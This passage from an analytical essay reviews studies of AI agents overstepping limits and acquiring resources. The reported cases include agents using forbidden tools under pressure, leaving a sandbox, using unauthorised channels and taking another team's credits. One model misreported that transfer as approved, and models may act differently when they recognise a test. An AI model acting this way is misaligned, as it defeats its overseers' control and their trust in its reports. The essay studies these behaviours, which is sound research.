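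Overreach also accounts for most of what OpenAI has disclosed. Its long-horizon model left a sandbox to post a result where the exercise required, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also cites two OpenAI reports from September 2026 on unauthorised communication, one involving a shared software store and the other temporary file-hosting services. A forbidden channel gives agents extra access, but this resembles empire-building only if they did not need the access for their tasks or kept it afterwards.

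### When the permitted route fails

Experiments can measure how often agents overreach when they have a reason to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models simulated jobs with two tools that were each supposed to complete the task. One was safe but always returned an error that the agent could not fix. The other worked, but the instructions forbade it and listed the harm it would do. The agent then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a shorter deadline, a threat to its resources or an offer of more authority.

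Models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios on average before any pressure, and in 46.9 per cent by the end. The final rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, the average rose to 64.2 per cent, although the warnings stayed the same. When asked directly, the models almost always agreed that the tool was off limits.

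These rates are high, but they measure overreach under strong pressure. The forbidden tool was the only one that worked, and the run ended as soon as the agent used it, so the agent could not build up or keep a surplus. The 2023 benchmark MACHIAVELLI, an early test of unethical and power-seeking behaviour, used text-based games.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, used calmer, more ordinary settings. Ten models worked on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service, and could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job under an account with a larger allowance than its own. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

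Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied whether the shortcut was permitted, useful or necessary.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 of 210 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent, while telling the model that success was critical made no difference. In the blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits to cover a 500-credit shortfall. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged 83 to be shortcuts to completing the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first.

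The last row of the table is the most relevant to empire-building. Agents that valued extra resources or control for their own sake should sometimes take them when doing so is allowed but pointless, and the tested agents did this only once in 210 runs. This is evidence against a strong general habit of acquiring. It is weaker evidence against a mild one, because a true rate of 2 or 3 per cent could still produce a single case in so few runs, and several of the tasks involved shutdown or maintenance controls instead of budgets and machines.

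### Choosing more access than the task needs

Agents take a surplus more readily when it comes as a more powerful tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also reach the user's emails and files. The agent was authorised to use all six, so if it chose a broad tool, it took a surplus but did not overreach.

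Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks when they had not yet tried a narrow one. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 65 per cent, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10 per cent.

The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and these had a large effect on which tools the agent chose. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five of the 544 tasks. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues count all of these choices as unnecessary because another narrow tool would have worked. But the agent did not know that, and after two failures a broad tool may have seemed a sensible precaution, much as a manager who has missed two deadlines might ask for more staff than she turns out to need.

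One of the test's five categories, temporal persistence, covers access that lasts longer than the task requires. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had their highest rates in this category, at 16.5 and 6.6 per cent respectively, although they were among the most restrained models overall. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring retention. However, an agent may choose a long-lasting permission for convenience and never use it again, and the test ended too early to show what happened to the access.

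Azarm and colleagues gave agents more time to accumulate things by having each one work through ten system-administration tasks in one continuous session. An agent could store tools during one task for use in the next. While setting up remote login for a client, for example, it could add its own key and log in again later. An AI judge flagged resource acquisition in 0.87 per cent of tasks on average. Of the 2,800 tasks in all, the judge flagged 51 for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those.

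Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.6 per cent, but some of its flagged behaviour looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain resources or access. It could see the names of later tasks in the queue and sometimes began them before anyone had assigned them. The judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, so the test may have missed some mild cases of agents taking more than they needed.

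Across all the models, the rate of flagged power-seeking was 1 per cent in tasks of five steps or fewer and 8.7 per cent in tasks of 16 to 20 steps. GPT-5.2's choice of tools and the blocked procedures follow a similar pattern. In these tests, agents mostly took more when their work was going badly, which suggests that they were trying to finish the task. Managers with free cash flow, by contrast, expand when things are going well.

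### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses run long enough for an agent to accumulate resources. But growth is usually part of the assignment, so an agent that makes a lot of money is only doing what it was asked to do. The results so far are mostly about how well agents can run a business. In one run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its vending machine. It appealed to executives for help, announced that the business was closing, and then complained about the fees it was still being charged.

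*AutoVend* (2026) sets a harder problem. The agent manages a network of machines and pays for a site visit each time it restocks one. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules.

These results are weak evidence about what more capable agents would do, because an agent, like a manager, can fail to build an empire by being bad at business. The simulations would be more informative if researchers also counted stock and machines that could not pay for themselves. An agent that kept buying them after this became clear would be enlarging the business at its owner's expense, as Jensen thought the oil companies did.

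### Turner's two predictions

Turner drew two predictions from his argument for intrinsic power-seeking. First, agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. Second, they will seek power outside the conditions they were trained in, but without seeming to serve a larger plan. He called the predictions vague and said that their failure would be some evidence against his argument. He published them in November 2024 and expected them to hold for systems built within three years, so about a year of that period remains.

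Nobody appears to have tested the first prediction properly. Gemini 2.5 Pro readily sought power when Azarm and colleagues told it to, but they did not try to steer it towards anything else, so it might have followed an instruction to write longer code comments just as readily.

*PropensityBench* compared offers of power with other kinds of pressure. Models used the forbidden tool more often when offered influence and authority, but also when faced with deadlines, financial losses or scarce resources, and the overall patterns were similar. This counts slightly against the idea that models find power unusually attractive. However, Turner's prediction is about how easily training or instructions can give an agent a goal, and a model could be easy to train to seek power even if an offer of promotion had little effect on it.

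The second prediction has mixed support. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users, and the broad tools in Yang and colleagues' test do not seem to have served a larger plan. But the prediction also requires agents to seek power, and most of these agents were only trying to finish a task. ROME's mining looks more like what Turner had in mind, since it had no obvious purpose. However, it happened during training, so it does not show that the habit carries over to new conditions.

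The preference for broad tools is the best evidence for Turner's mild version, in which an agent tends to take a little more than it needs. One reader of Turner's post *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* suggested instead that an agent for which seeking power has often worked might lean towards seeking too much of it, while still valuing it only as a means. The choice of tools fits that explanation at least as well, especially since GPT-5.2 rarely chose a broad tool until a narrow one had failed. So far, the first prediction is untested and the second has some support, though not enough to show that any agent values power for its own sake.

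### Why quiet hoarding may go unnoticed

The public incidents came to light because they set off alarms. A firewall flagged ROME's traffic, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides its origin. An agent that kept two idle machines within its allowance would set off neither alarm, and an owner who found them would have little reason to publish a report. The incidents therefore probably overrepresent dramatic overreach and underrepresent both the mild surplus-taking that Turner describes and agents that return what they do not need, which attract even less attention.

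Controlled tests avoid this problem, but agents may recognise them as tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the model did not take the shortcut. They could not count models that recognised the test without mentioning it. AISI is also unsure how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A model that believes it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might attack a real person it believes is fictional.

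An agent's own explanation can also mislead. Gemini 3 Flash moved another team's credits without permission, then described this as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception. But a researcher who relied on the agent's final report would have recorded that it followed the rules. Records of what an agent holds are therefore better evidence than its own explanation for holding it.

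The biggest gap concerns retention, because most experiments end when the agent completes the task or breaks a rule, which is when retention would begin. A study of the records department that ended when the land register was finished would likewise have missed that its head kept all twelve posts.

### An experiment that would separate the grades

A firm could fill this gap with its coding agent and some inexpensive machines. The agent would receive ordinary programming jobs and an allowance of $p$ machines. The researchers would work out beforehand how many machines each job needed, including a sensible reserve, and call that number $n$. They would then record the largest number the agent took, $h$, and the number it still held after the firm had closed the job and told it that no more work was coming, $k$. The three measures would be:

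$$\text{overreach} = \max(0,\ \min(h,n) - p)$$

$$\text{surplus} = \max(0,\ h - n)$$

$$\text{retention} = k$$

Suppose an agent is allowed ten machines and the job needs twelve. The agent takes fifteen and keeps three after the job ends. It has overreached by two machines, taken a surplus of three and retained three. If the job had needed eight and the agent had taken ten and returned them all, its only fault would have been a surplus of two.

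The researchers would vary one thing at a time. Some jobs would need more machines than the allowance, to measure overreach. Others would need fewer, and the spare machines would be free in some runs and costly in others. After the job closed, the agent would have time to release its machines, renew them or reserve more. In some runs, the firm would tell the agent that another job might follow, which would give it a practical reason to keep some machines. Comparing these runs with the others would show how much the agent kept machines to prepare for later work.

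If the agent kept machines without that reason, a further comparison would help explain why. In some runs, experimenters could also offer it something just as easy to get and just as useless for the job, but which gave it no control over anything, such as extra copies of a finished report. Keeping the machines but leaving the copies would be better evidence of the preference Turner describes than collecting both, since an agent that collected both might simply take whatever was available.

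The same set-up could test his first prediction. Researchers would train one copy of the agent to have more machines by the end of each job and another to have more reports, then compare how many training examples each needed. They would have to make the two goals equally easy, or the comparison would measure difficulty instead.

The experiment would have to be large. If agents kept useless machines in 0.5 per cent of runs, researchers would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. To distinguish reliably between rates of 1 per cent and 3 per cent, they would need nearly 800 runs in each condition. They would also have to leave each session open after the work finished, so that the agent could give the machines back.
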